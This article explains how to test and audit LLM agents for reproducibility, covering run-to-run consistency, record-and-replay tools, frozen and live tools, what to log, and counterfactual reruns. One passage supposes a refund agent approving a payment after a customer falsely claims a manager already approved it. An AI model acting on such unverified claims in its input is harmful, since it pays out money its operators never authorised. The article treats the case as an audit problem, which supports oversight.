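In one case, a difference in tool arguments changed the evidence an agent found but not its decision. Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in three runs and escalated a data error each time. In the first run, it worded its search for past fixes differently and found nothing. In the other two, it found an entry on 50 earlier cases that people had resolved by escalation.

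Many other differences in arguments are harmless. In the same case, the agent worded its reason for using the escalation tool differently in each run, which an exact comparison counts as a mismatch. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, studied 1,140 runs of six models on office tasks at temperature 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. The final texts were identical less than 5% of the time.

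Agents with more consistent tool sequences completed 90% of their runs correctly, compared with 61% for less consistent agents. Yagubyan found no significant link between consistent arguments and success, but those tasks used simulated tools that tolerated small differences, so "Alice" and "alice" could return the same contact. In a payment, even a small change to an account number matters. The shop could therefore require exact matches for order numbers, accounts and amounts, and have a person review differences in free text.

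Variation falls when the task leaves the agent little choice. In another test in *DFAH-Bench*, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 compared internal and external records with the same four tools every time. Each model ran every case eight times. Apart from one case excluded for formatting failures, the decisions, texts, arguments and results all repeated exactly.

The same paper also tested two automatic checks that allowed proposed banking actions, blocked them or held them for review. One gave consistent answers 98.7% of the time, but only 54.5% of its answers matched the written rules. The other was consistent 93.1% of the time, and 82.6% of its answers matched the rules.

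### Replaying a run from its recording

A recording makes a run repeatable even if the model would answer differently today. During the original run, software saves each response from the model and the tools. During a replay, the agent's code runs again but receives the saved responses instead of new ones.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for this to work:

1. The task, starting state, code and configuration are the same as before.
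2. The agent's own software always does the same thing with the same inputs.
3. The recording contains every model response, tool result and outside input that affected the run, and every scheduling decision.
4. Before the replay returns a saved response, it checks that the new request has the same content and comes at the same point in the run.

None of these conditions requires a deterministic model, so a perfect replay doesn't show that the model would repeat itself. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) reports perfect fidelity in 250 replays of five workloads, with 98.3% lower median latency per step. The project page for the tool, *agrepl*, describes a replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution", so the fidelity score shows that the tool retrieved what it had saved.

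Buyers should check what a vendor means by "exact" replay. *NovaFabric*'s "exact" mode reports whether a recording has a fixed software environment and a seed for every call, without running anything. Its "mocked" mode reruns the agent's code with saved responses. *NovaFabric* doesn't claim to reproduce hosted models' responses byte for byte.

Replay software needs a way to find the right saved response. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that hashes the whole request, including the messages, model name and tool definitions, and uses the hash to look up the response. Permissive mode sends a changed request to the live model, while strict mode stops the replay at the first event that differs from the recording. The demonstration produced the same 671 events on each run, including 103 model calls, but it used saved responses throughout.

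A hash alone can't distinguish two identical requests. If the shop's agent checks a parcel's status in the morning and again in the afternoon, the two requests may have the same hash but different answers. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) solves this by numbering each call, so the second check receives the second saved answer.

### Frozen tools and live tools

An investigator can choose which parts of a run to take from the recording and which to run again, depending on which question about the refund they want to answer.

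| Model | Tools | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved responses | Saved responses | Does the shop's own code still produce the recorded outcome? |
| Saved responses | Run again with new code | Would the new code have stopped the mistake? |
| Runs again | Saved responses | Would the model make the same choices with the same information? |
| Runs again | Run again | What would the agent do today? |

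Suppose an auditor reruns last year's refund with live tools, and the agent refuses because the order record now shows that the customer has already been paid. The refusal doesn't mean that the original approval was wrong. With frozen tools, the agent would see the order as it stood on the day of the request, and the rerun couldn't pay the customer twice.

But a recording contains results only for the calls the agent originally made. If the model runs again and checks the warehouse's records for the first time, there is no saved result to return. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *DynamicMCPBench*, a benchmark where 88% of the tasks read live data. An unrecorded call returns an error, so an agent that finds a valid new route can fail the task. An auditor should record such a case as "not covered" instead of counting it as a different decision. The shop could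 also keep a dated copy of its database, so that a rerun could make new queries on the old data.

Rerunning only the tools is useful for testing a repair. In one of Chawla and Koul's six test incidents, a refund tool bases the amount on the order number, so it might pay $1,042 for order 1042. The developer adds a limit on refunds, then replays the incident using the model's recorded first response and running the tool's new code live. The test fails with the old code and passes with the new.

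If the tool's response also came from the recording, the test would show the excessive refund whether or not the developer had repaired the tool. Chawla and Koul demonstrated this by making 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Tests that reran the tools caught 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through, while tests that used only saved responses caught none. Another 110 changes had no effect with the recorded inputs, so the shop would need recordings of other refunds to test them.

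Recording with Chronicle added only 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per call, and its full replays were identical in all 20 repetitions. But the incidents used simulated models and had only three steps each, and Chronicle doesn't yet handle parallel tool calls.

### What to store

For each run, the shop should store:

- the complete request to the model as sent, with the model's exact identifier and all settings
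- the model's raw response and the decision that software extracted from it
- the name, arguments, result, time and position of each tool call
- the versions of the prompts, tools, policies and agent software
- any other input that affected the run, such as the current date, a random number or an employee's approval
- errors, retries and the reason the run ended.

Exact regeneration on the shop's own servers also needs the hardware and batch records described earlier. Recordings can contain passwords and personal data, so Chronicle removes sensitive values before it saves anything.

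The exact model identifier matters because product names are easy to confuse. A version of *Replayable Financial Agents* labelled one model Claude Opus 4.5, but *DFAH-Bench* later identified it as Claude Opus 4.

The records also need links between them. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 runs of agents that developed trading strategies, with a language model as the auditor. When the files were organised by stage and linked, the auditor found all the evidence it looked for, and all 44 runs could be replayed. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were in no particular order, and 27.6% when it had only the final files. No run could be replayed in either case. The shop could give every file the refund's case number and a reference to the step that produced it.

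Consistent logs can still be incomplete. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs. Agreement between repeated runs stayed perfect because every record had lost the same information. A check for required tools detected the deletions in only half the runs, since the other half didn't need those tools. Comparing the records with a second set, written when each tool finished, detected every deletion. The shop can similarly compare the agent's log with its payment provider's list of refunds.

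### What a log can't answer

The agent might wrongly approve a refund after reading a customer's claim that the manager had already approved it. The log would show that the model read the claim, but not whether the claim caused the approval.

To find out, the shop has to rerun the agent without the sentence and keep everything else the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim about why an agent failed should rest on this kind of test or on a method validated by such tests. Many studies instead ask a person or a language model to read the log and name the cause. According to Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, the best of these log-reading methods identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time on one benchmark.

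Shah's software keeps the steps before a chosen point, reruns the agent from there many times, and measures how often the bad outcome returns. Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. So far, the method has passed tests only on small artificial examples with known causes.

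These experiments also depend on restoring the agent's environment correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies had the same data and seed as the original run, but they restarted the sequence of random numbers from the beginning instead of continuing from the saved point.

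With a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and with a 20% rate, 20 of the 24 did. Copies of the same state always matched one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. Checking only the final result would have missed it too, because that result was the same even in the runs that differed. When the researchers also restored the position in the random sequence, all 24 runs matched the original at both failure rates.

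With a hosted model, the shop can't restore the random numbers the provider used. Shah reports that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replays exactly. For hosted models, Shah's software measures how often a replay repeats the original actions. The shop would have to run the refund many times both with and without the customer's sentence. If the agent approved 90 of 100 runs with the sentence and 40 of 100 without it, the sentence clearly raised the chance of approval. Even then, the shop couldn't be certain that the sentence caused the agent to approve this particular refund, since the agent also approved 40 runs without it.
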